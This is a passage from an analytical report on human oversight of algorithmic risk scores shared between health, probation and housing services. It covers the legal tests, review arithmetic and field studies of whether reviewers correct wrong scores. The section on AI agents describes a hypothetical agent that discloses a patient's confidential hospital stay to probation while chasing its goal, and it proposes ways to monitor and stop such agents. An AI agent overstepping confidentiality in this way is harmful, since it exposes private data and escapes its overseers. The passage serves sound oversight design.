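The probation officer has some causal power, because the man will report monthly if she rejects the suggestion and her office respects her decision. Some reviewers have only what Sterz and colleagues call *pseudo-options*, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Advisers in Polish job centres came close to this between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. The advisers could formally change the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, reports in *Human Oversight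 of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that they had too much work and too little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The probation officer's rejection changes only how often the man reports. The 17 stays in the partnership's system, where a housing officer may still act on it.

Her main problem is that she can't tell whether the man's score of 17 reflects a psychotic episode last month or a run of missed appointments eight years ago, though she may have known him for a year. Giving her the file would solve this but breach medical confidentiality. The partnership could instead send each score with the date of the latest record it uses, a measure of its uncertainty, and the name of a clinician who can check the file and answer questions.

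That clinician would know only the man's file and the officer knows only the man himself, so neither knows enough alone. The definition allows several people to share responsibility for a risk if each meets the conditions. It does not cover a group that meets them only jointly, although Sterz and colleagues say one could adapt it. Cross-institution systems probably need that adaptation, because knowledge is often split between institutions.

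Self-control depends largely on working conditions. With 60 scores to clear before lunch, the officer may know she ought to phone the clinician and still not do it.

The rule about written reasons mostly affects her intentions. It deters careless or prejudiced rejections and leaves a record of them, but Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after an override may hold back when they think they have no good explanation. The officer can't explain any fault in the medical evidence, because she can't see it. She can still reject the score, but the partnership has made that option unattractive. It could ask for a sentence of reasons whichever way she decides, or accept "I could not check the basis of this score" as a reason.

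Employers can also damage an overseer's intentions more directly. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, matched tax and welfare records to recover overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but the EDPS reports that performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and that many employees processed them without proper review. The probation officer may have no such target, but she both decides about the man and is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. If she leaves him on monthly reporting and he then has a crisis, her override will be on file, but if he loses his job because of weekly reporting, probably nobody will connect that with the score.

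A choice that exists only on paper may also change how reviewers see themselves. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), some participants oversaw a drone without having a meaningful choice about what it did. They felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash than participants who had a choice. The result concerns feelings, in a setting very different from a probation office, but a reviewer who feels unconnected to the outcome seems less likely to pick up the phone. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which adopts the same four conditions, suggests that a motivating and satisfying job could make fitting intentions more likely, though it can't stop someone with bad intentions.

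### Whose reasons the system should follow

Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions may receive scores based on the wrong factors. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) therefore look at the whole arrangement of people, software and rules. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant their two necessary conditions for meaningful human control to apply more widely.

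*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. We can test for it by asking what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals.

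*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react morally to that person because of those effects.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, except that they must be human. They could belong to legislators, designers or the people who use the system. A system can meet the condition while pursuing a bad goal, if it responds to the bad reasons of whoever deployed it. The partners would have to decide what their score should respond to.

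Suppose the man starts going to a crisis clinic every week. For the health service, this is a reason to offer him more help, but for the probation service it may be a reason to relax his supervision, because he is getting treatment. It may not matter at all to the council's housing office. If his score rises, the change is right for the health service, wrong for probation and unjustified for housing. As with a joint ranking, a single score cannot reflect the reasons of all three.

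The officer is about to restrict a man's freedom, and the reasons that can justify this come from the man's sentence and the law on probation. Each institution should therefore base its decisions on its own legal reasons, even though it would be convenient for all of them to follow those of the health service, which runs the model. The health service's reasons apply when its clinicians choose which patients to call. The man has reasons too, such as keeping a job that weekly reporting would disrupt. The partnership's records probably don't contain them, but the officer can ask him.

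Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators as part of the system, so the officer can supply the responsiveness that the score lacks, but only if she knows what the score measures. If she reads 17 as "dangerous" when it means "likely to need care", she will take a reason to treat someone as a reason to control them.

The tracing condition is also at risk here. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone may be acting in good faith, yet nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, as the condition requires. The same could easily happen between the partnership's analysts and probation officers. To prevent this, a named person at the partnership would have to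 understand how probation uses the scores and accept responsibility for that use, or the officers would need enough training to understand the model's limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such checks possible. Checking is a lot to ask of one officer, so her employer should do it before joining the partnership.

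The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same system. If a programme director understands both the model and its use in probation, accepts responsibility for it, and has made sure that the scores respond to the right reasons, tracking and tracing could both hold even though the officer approves everything without reading it. Sterz and colleagues would still call the officer's oversight ineffective. Both views matter in practice because the director can fix a model that treats every missed appointment as a warning sign, but only someone who deals with a particular man is likely to find out that he missed his appointment because the clinic had the wrong address.

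### When the law treats a decision as human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data also require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A man on probation can hardly consent freely to a score that affects his supervision, so the partnership would probably need such a law if its decisions counted as solely automated.

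Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Since the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, institutions can much less safely assume that an official's signature takes a decision outside Article 22. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to do things such as repay a loan. A woman failed to get a loan after the lender received negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about it, SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court that heard her case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal was a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain the logic of the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't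 know it.

The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court saw a risk that organisations would get round Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation for someone else's decision. The scoring company must therefore comply as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national exemption covered SCHUFA's scoring, so the ruling did not settle whether that scoring was lawful.

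Like the lender, the probation officer acts on a score she can't explain. Supervision isn't a contract, so the ruling does not apply directly, but the worry about a gap between three parties seems just as strong when two of them are public bodies. However, the GDPR does not cover authorities when they process data to carry out criminal penalties. A separate EU directive does, with its own limits on automated decisions. Probation may therefore fall under that directive while the health service that calculates the score remains under the GDPR.

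If the ruling does extend to public bodies, the legal status of the health service's calculation depends on how officers in another institution use it. The same calculation might be an automated decision in a probation office that follows almost every suggestion, but only advice in one that treats the score as one fact among many. The health service can find out which applies only by collecting records of how officers respond, so a partnership should agree to collect these before it sends out any scores.

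The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that institutions presume a decision is automated whenever reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The EDPS does not present its paper as an interpretation of the law, but the advice is prudent. One example in the paper is HART, a tool that Durham police in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers officially made the decisions, but they often followed the tool in practice.

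Britain has since changed its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. These provisions, in force since February 2026, allow significant automated decisions on most kinds of data, as long as people receive information about the decision and can comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so the definition matters most for scores like the partnership's. The Act puts the same definition into the separate rules for law enforcement and lets ministers specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

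If the officer phones the clinician, asks the man about his job, and then agrees with the suggestion, her involvement is meaningful. If she accepts the 17 because she can't think of a reason to write down for rejecting it, her involvement probably isn't meaningful. The man reports weekly in both cases, so an inspector who looked only at outcomes could not tell the two decisions apart.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to the design of a system. Developers of high-risk systems must make it possible for people to oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the circumstances, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

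- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it,
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output, and
- intervene or stop the system.

Article 26 adds that the institution using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues, who worked from the text as it stood just before adoption, find that these provisions match their conditions fairly well, except that little in them corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They also point out that Article 14 mentions understanding the output but not the input. In the probation case, the partnership could therefore train the officer in the model's general limits, teach her what a score of 17 means and give her a button to reject it, and then plausibly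 claim to comply even though she knows nothing about the records behind the score.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, which include many in law enforcement and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until then, the rules on automated decisions are the main binding EU test of human involvement in a system like the partnership's.

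### The arithmetic of review

None of these tests specifies how long a review should take, but the total time depends heavily on how many people the system flags. Suppose a model covers 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are at risk. It correctly flags 80 percent of those at risk (800 people) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 99,000 (4,950 people). Reviewers therefore receive 5,750 flags, of which only 13.9 percent are correct. Spending half an hour on each flag would take 2,875 hours.

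That is less than two full-time jobs at 1,600 working hours a year, so a public body could afford it for decisions that seriously affect people. Half an hour is enough to read a short file and perhaps make one phone call. If managers allow only five minutes, the total falls to 479 hours, but reviewers have no time for the call. Requiring written reasons only for rejections adds to the imbalance, because rejecting all 4,950 wrong flags at ten minutes of writing each would take another 825 hours.

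A good reviewer in this example would reject about six flags out of seven. She may find that hard to believe, particularly if she was taught that the model finds 80 percent of people at risk. Managers might also see a rejection rate of 86 percent as obstruction. Both she and her managers need to know what share of flags are correct.

The share of recommendations that officials follow means little until one knows which cases it covers and how often the tool is wrong. The EDPS mentions an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That figure alone does not show whether the police were rubber-stamping. In the example above, a perfect reviewer who removed all 4,950 wrong flags would still agree with the model about roughly 95 percent of the 100,000 people, because most of them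 were never flagged. If she instead followed 95 percent of the *flags*, at least 4,660 of the wrong ones would remain.

### Where people can intervene

Reviewing individual flags is only one form of oversight, and it misses some problems. An officer may notice that one man's score is wrong, but not that the model raises the score of everyone who changes doctor. She also never sees the 200 people at risk whom the model did not flag.

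Setting the threshold can have a larger effect than anything the reviewers do. If the partnership raises the threshold, the model might find 60 percent of those at risk and wrongly flag 2 percent of the rest.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom the model flags | 800 | 600 |
| People at risk whom it misses | 200 | 400 |
| Wrong flags | 4,950 | 1,980 |
| Share of flagged people at risk | 13.9% | 23.3% |
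| Review time at half an hour each | 2,875 hours | 1,290 hours |

The higher threshold saves 1,585 hours and spares 2,970 people a wrong flag, but misses another 200 people at risk. The lower threshold is probably better if a flag leads to an offer of counselling, while the higher one may be better if it leads to weekly reporting. So the health service and the probation service have good reason to use different thresholds, and the people who oversee each service's decisions should be able to set that service's threshold.

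Oversight of the whole programme means looking at many cases together and having the authority to change or suspend the system. Reviewers can check a sample of decisions, but the EDPS warns that this usually catches mistakes only after they have done harm, and that it does not help people outside the sample. Samples are also weak at finding missed cases. With the lower threshold, the model leaves 94,250 people unflagged, of whom 200 are at risk. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged people would contain about two who are at risk, and roughly one sample in eight would contain none. Reviewers would do better to draw part of the sample from groups for which they suspect the model works badly, while keeping some of it random in case their suspicions are wrong.

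Programme managers can also change how individual reviews work. The EDPS and Sterz and colleagues both discuss having reviewers form a judgement before they see the system's output, so that the score does not anchor their thinking. Under the *four-eyes principle*, two people assess each case. If the second person sees the first one's conclusion, they can reflect on it, but they may also be inclined to agree. They are less likely to influence each other if they assess the case separately. For the partnership, the natural pair is a clinician and a probation officer, each drawing on their own institution's knowledge. A second half-hour review of every flag would double the total to 5,750 hours, so the partnership might reserve it for decisions that restrict someone's freedom.

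Oversight also belongs in the decision to deploy the system at all. The EDPS objects to using human review to justify deploying a defective algorithm, because the errors may be subtle and the reviewers short of time. Before relying on human review, officials should therefore test whether reviewers can catch the system's errors. Officials also need the power to refuse deployment. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

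The EDPS also takes up Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. Institutions would have to justify deployment in a detailed report, limit how long overseers serve, involve several people or bodies in decisions, and publish the results of oversight tests. This approach suits partnerships well because the bodies that benefit from a shared system are usually the ones that decide whether to keep it. It would take time and money, and nobody seems to have tested all these measures together in a public service.

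### AI agents that act in several departments

All of this assumes that a person can consider a recommendation before it is carried out. An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as searching databases, filling in forms and sending messages, and it may not pause for review between them.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) sorts government AI into five types by what each allows officials and citizens to do.

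- *Hand-coded* systems follow rules that people wrote.
- *Glass-box* systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still inspect them. The Allegheny tool is their example.
- *Black-box* systems learn rules that even experts can't meaningfully inspect.
- *General-purpose* systems, such as large language models, start from broad training, often by an outside company, and institutions then adapt them to particular tasks.
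- *Agentic* systems, usually built on general-purpose ones, act over time with some autonomy.

Officials can usually examine an output from the first four types before acting on it. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that oversight of agents has to happen while they are running, which means monitoring them, limiting what they may do and intervening before they finish.

Suppose the partnership gives an agent the goal of preventing the man from losing his flat. The agent finds that he is in hospital, asks the ward for a discharge date, moves his probation appointment, and applies to the council for a payment towards his rent. Each step is sensible, but the agent gives the probation service the reason for moving the appointment, which reveals a hospital stay that the man's doctor might have kept confidential. An official who checked only the probation step would see a helpful message about a new date.

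Checking every step would be slow and could still miss such problems. If an agent took 40 steps per case and each check took two minutes, reviewing 5,750 cases would take about 7,700 hours, compared with 2,875 for the half-hour reviews. The confidentiality breach would still be hard to spot because a reviewer would have to connect a hospital record with a message to probation.

In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether public bodies are set up for this kind of oversight. They interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The officials described specialist units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity, which get involved when, for example, a project starts or the data it uses changes. These units have considerable power, including vetoes,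 but oversight generally stops once they approve a project. Some interviewees said staff cut back their plans before consulting the units.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents will need continuous oversight, more technical understanding inside the departments using them, and better coordination between departments. They want operational staff to do much of the daily monitoring under central coordination. Some oversight would have to stay at the centre, because working with an agent may affect the judgement of the staff supervising it. Interviewees warned that staff already had heavy workloads and saw new oversight duties as a burden, which is a serious obstacle to the plan.

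These conclusions are plausible, but the evidence behind them is thin. The six officials had all taken a course on AI that the first author coordinated. They described how their agencies oversee existing digital projects, so the claims about agents are largely inferences. Other evidence is scarce too. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found no empirical study of an agentic system. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, which may partly explain this. The closest public-sector example Rystrøm and colleagues describe is Bürokratt, an Estonian chatbot that began with hand-coded rules. Its developers are adding a language model that can fetch information from government databases, and the long-term aim is for it to coordinate the agents of different public bodies.

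With so little evidence, public bodies have to reason from the general conditions for oversight. An agent that only reads records within one department is easier to control than one that sends information to another department or changes a person's entitlements. The partnership could require a person's approval before any step that crosses an institutional boundary or is hard to reverse, and let the agent take other steps without approval as long as they are logged. In the man's case, the agent would have had to stop before it contacted probation, and someone who knew the rules on medical confidentiality could have removed the reason from the message.

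Stopping an agent also has to work across institutions. If the probation officer stops it after it has applied for the rent payment, the council still has the application and the hospital may still be preparing a reply. Each institution therefore needs to be able to stop the agent within its own systems, and at least one person needs the authority to stop it everywhere and find out which of its actions are still under way.

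## Whether human reviewers correct wrong recommendations

A probation officer may have the authority to reject a score, the time to consider it and a clinician to phone, and still reject scores that were right. Researchers have studied whether reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones in child protection offices, in courts and in experiments with officials, with mixed results. Child protection workers have mostly used scores sensibly and have sometimes corrected them. Judges have gained little from scores, and in one study of bail decisions, most judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have. None of these studies tested reviewers who receive a recommendation from another institution and can't see the records behind it.

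### Good overrides and bad ones

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a reviewer follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In an *error of omission*, she fails to act because the system did not alert her. *Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it fits what the reviewer already believes, such as a stereotype about a group. A *beneficial override* replaces a wrong recommendation with a right decision, and a *harmful override* replaces a right recommendation with a wrong decision.

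To tell these apart, researchers need to know what the reviewer decided with the advice, what she would have decided without it, and what the correct decision was. Suppose a tool makes a yes-or-no recommendation in 200 cases and is right in 160. A reviewer overrides 20 of the recommendations but chooses which ones no better than at random, so she rejects 16 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones.

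| | Tool alone | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions when the tool is right (160 cases) | 160 | 115 | 144 |
| Right decisions when the tool is wrong (40 cases) | 0 | 25 | 4 |
| Right decisions in all 200 cases | 160 | 140 | 148 |

The advice helps the reviewer overall, since she is right 148 times instead of 140. But it also turns at least 21 right decisions into wrong ones, which is automation bias, and she would be right more often if she never overrode the tool. If all 20 of her overrides had corrected wrong recommendations, she would have been right 180 times. She agrees with the tool in 90 percent of cases whether or not her overrides are correct, so the agreement rate cannot be used to tell a good reviewer from a poor one.

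Spanish police agree with VioGén, a tool that rates domestic violence risk, in 95 percent of cases, but this shows little about whether they correct its wrong recommendations. Even a record of later attacks would not settle whether the police were right to agree, because the protection given to a woman rated as high risk may prevent an attack.

### A faulty score in Allegheny County

After Allegheny County introduced its screening tool in August 2016, a software fault made some database queries return zeros, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. To see how staff responded to wrong scores, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 referrals.

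Screeners were good at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of families whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. They investigated families with the highest correct scores at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Later outcomes support their judgement, as in the same 11-to-15 band the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

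Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk referrals "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss them. They investigated 66 percent of all referrals with this label and 57 percent of those that should not have had it. Most of the errors were small, so many of the wrongly labelled referrals probably had correct scores only slightly below the cut-off.

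These results have two limits. The researchers judged the screeners mainly against the corrected score, which is itself a prediction. The screeners were also well placed to catch the errors, because they could still look up the correct records in the county's database. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners had this access and had learned the job before the tool existed.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool arrived. That isn't necessarily worse. But if people learn to spot the tool's errors by working without it, an office will lose that ability as its senior staff leave.

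### Who gets investigated

Staff can also correct a pattern across many cases without correcting any particular score. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened in Allegheny County if the tool had made the decisions alone. After the county sent them better data, they repeated the calculations for 35,697 children in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

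| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The tool's gap is wide partly because it would have sent more children of both groups to investigation. But the relative difference is also larger. Black children would have been 36 percent more likely than white children to be investigated if the tool had decided alone, compared with 16 percent when workers used it.

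The county never proposed to let the tool decide alone, so the comparison is with a hypothetical system. The gap hardly changed from what it was before the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse (2026), who also studied the tool's introduction, finds however that it reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both screening and removals from home. Both findings can be true, because a tool can narrow a gap when workers use it with judgement but widen it if it replaces them.

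A smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were right, and the evidence on their accuracy is weak. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right about 51.0 percent of children, and workers with the tool were right about 46.5 percent. With the better data, the tool alone was right about 48.4 percent and workers with the tool about 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that the comparison measures workers by the tool's targets, which the workers are not trying to predict.

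GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary for general readers, describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker thought a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with the family's situation today. This example is especially relevant to linked data, since the worker could discount the old record only because it was visible. Someone who saw only the final score could not have known that a prison term had raised it.

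### The Colorado trial

A randomised trial in one Colorado county provides better evidence, because it measured what happened to children with and without the advice. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) covers 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial randomised whether the team discussing a family could see a score, and families kept the same assignment if they were reported again.

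The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home within two years, as in Allegheny County. It relied mostly on earlier child protection records and used nothing from the new report. A team of about five people read out the new report, looked up the score and then had to agree on a decision. They could ignore the score without penalty, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

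Grimon and Mills checked the results against statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see a score had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries. A difference this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the figure is promising but not conclusive. An index of six kinds of hospital visit that can point to maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations, and a drop this large would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not how they combined them.

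The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, rather than by following the score. They investigated about 30 percent of referrals with or without it, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. When teams had the tool, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without it. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards.

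Notes from the meetings give some evidence of how this happened. Teams with a score wrote more often about custody, siblings and changes in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history, which left teams more attention for the current report. Almost all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

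The law did not allow a group in which the tool decided alone, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the tool, this did no better than the teams' decisions. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign that this would have protected them better. A rule that made investigation compulsory for the highest scores, similar to Allegheny's, would probably have added little. Uninvestigated children with a score of 20 went on to have about 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average when teams worked without the tool, but only about 0.1 more when teams could see the score.

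Only 170 of the children in the trial were Black, and although the differences in harm between groups roughly halved, the trial was too small to rule out chance. An earlier version of the paper reported this result as highly significant because of a software problem. The tool's developer also helps lead the research programme that includes the trial. The tool gave the team a score rather than instructions, so the trial shows that people can use incomplete advice well, but it doesn't directly show that they can reject wrong instructions.

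### Judges and bail

Experiments in court have been less encouraging. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person must pay cash bail or can go home on a *signature bond*, which requires no payment. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation. In a randomised trial, the judge saw the recommendation in some cases but not others.

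*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) used preliminary data from this trial and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It also found signs that the advice made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used 1,891 cases to test whether the advice improved the decisions.

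This is hard to measure because nobody knows what a person who had to pay bail would have done on a signature bond. The tool's effect on mistakes can still be estimated if cases are randomly assigned to be heard with or without it. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases without the tool and 1,000 with it, and releases 700 people on signature bonds each time. Without the tool, 100 of the 700 commit a new crime, and with it only 80 do. Because the cases were assigned at random, about the same number of people in each group, *N*, would have stayed out of trouble if released. The judge therefore imposes bail needlessly on *N* − 600 people in the first group and *N* − 620 in the second. Adding the new crimes gives *N* − 500 mistakes without the tool and *N* − 540 with it, so the tool prevents 40 mistakes whatever *N* is.

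In the real trial, when the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 52 percent of cases after seeing the recommendation, compared with 43 percent without seeing it. Yet the share of mistaken decisions stayed the same. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, largely because it would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it, so the judge was right overall not to follow it more often.

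That conclusion depends on how one counts mistakes. If a needless bail counts as much as a missed violent crime, and few released people commit violent crimes, whoever releases more people will usually make fewer mistakes. Someone who thinks a missed violent crime is twenty times as bad as a needless bail might rank the judge and the tool differently. The trial also covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out.

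Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a larger group of judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). When judges overrode a bail algorithm, 90 percent of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. A court that looked only at the average result of its judges' overrides would not see how many were harmful or which few judges improved on the algorithm.

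Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes from the wider research on pretrial and sentencing decisions that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects. This makes it less likely that judges will simply obey a score, or that a score will make them much better at deciding.

### Advice that discriminates

Discriminatory advice is harder for reviewers to catch, because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

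The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and the scandal may have made the civil servants more cautious. All three experiments tested for automation bias by checking whether people trusted an algorithm more than an expert, which would not detect people who rely too heavily on both.

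*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a larger experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow advice from a system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness and wanted more guidance on when to override the system.

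This result is not surprising, since reviewing one applicant at a time rarely reveals a pattern across many. The Allegheny workers reduced a gap case by case by discounting particular facts in families' records, but they could do this without recognising that the tool treated one group more harshly.

### Why the results differ

Whether reviewers correct wrong recommendations seems to depend most on what they know independently of the tool. Allegheny's screeners heard the call and could open the records. Colorado's teams knew what the new report alleged, which was not among the tool's inputs. The judges who overrode well also used information the algorithm lacked. A reviewer who sees only the facts the model has already used has little basis for correcting it.

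Grimon and Mills therefore suggest that leaving some information out of a tool may help people and the tool complement each other, provided that the tool stays accurate enough. This is a reason against linking ever more records, because a model that uses every institution's records might predict slightly better but leave the reviewer with nothing to add. The gain in accuracy would not be worth that loss if reviewers are the main safeguard against the model's mistakes.

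Time probably matters too, though the evidence is less direct. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research that links time pressure and complicated tasks with overreliance. In Colorado, however, the gains were largest in complicated cases, including the quarter of discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes. Perhaps teams can handle complexity when they can stop to discuss it. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, spent two years studying an agency where caseworkers had to repair the disruption that faulty tools caused while facing deadlines and limited resources. A simple tool there did lead to better outcomes, but only after the agency invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

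Reviewers also get little feedback on their overrides. A judge may find out that someone he released committed a crime, but he never learns that someone he detained would have behaved well. A screener may hear what an investigator found, but is unlikely to hear about a family she dismissed unless somebody reports it again. This one-sided feedback could make both too strict. None of these studies varied the feedback that reviewers received, so its effect is unknown. Offices could test it cheaply by sending some reviewers regular summaries of what happened after they followed or rejected advice.

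A small obstacle doesn't seem to stop people from overriding recommendations. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss "mandatory" referrals, and they still dismissed about a third of them. Colorado's teams faced no penalty for overriding. These cases can't show what happens under heavier pressure, such as the targets that Robodebt's staff worked under.

None of the field studies gave officials advice from a language model. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested one on the Dane County cases, but as a replacement for the judge, and it made worse decisions than the judge did. That test doesn't show how officials respond to a language model's advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites earlier experiments with other kinds of algorithm in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the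 explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Language models usually give fluent reasons for what they recommend, so officials may find a wrong recommendation from one harder to reject than a score given without reasons. Public bodies should test whether this happens before they rely on results from older tools.

### When the advice comes from another institution

Allegheny County comes closest to a test of a cross-institution system, since its score draws on jail and health records. But its screeners could open the underlying data, and workers in Colorado could look up nearly everything their tool used. The favourable results therefore come from offices where reviewers had access to all or nearly all of the data, and lack of that access is what makes cross-institution review difficult.

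Suppose the faulty queries had occurred in the health service's system from the probation example. The model counts a man's three recent hospital admissions as zero, so the probation officer receives a score of 6 instead of 17. Allegheny's screeners could have looked up the admissions, but the probation officer can't, and unless the man mentions them, she has no reason to doubt the 6. If the partnership sends her only high scores, she won't know that the model assessed him.

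She is better placed to correct errors about the man's present circumstances. If his score is high because he missed appointments, and she knows he was starting a new job that month, she has information the model lacks, as Colorado's teams did. So reviewers in another institution can probably correct some errors of this kind, but few errors in the records themselves. Someone in the institution that holds the records has to catch the rest.

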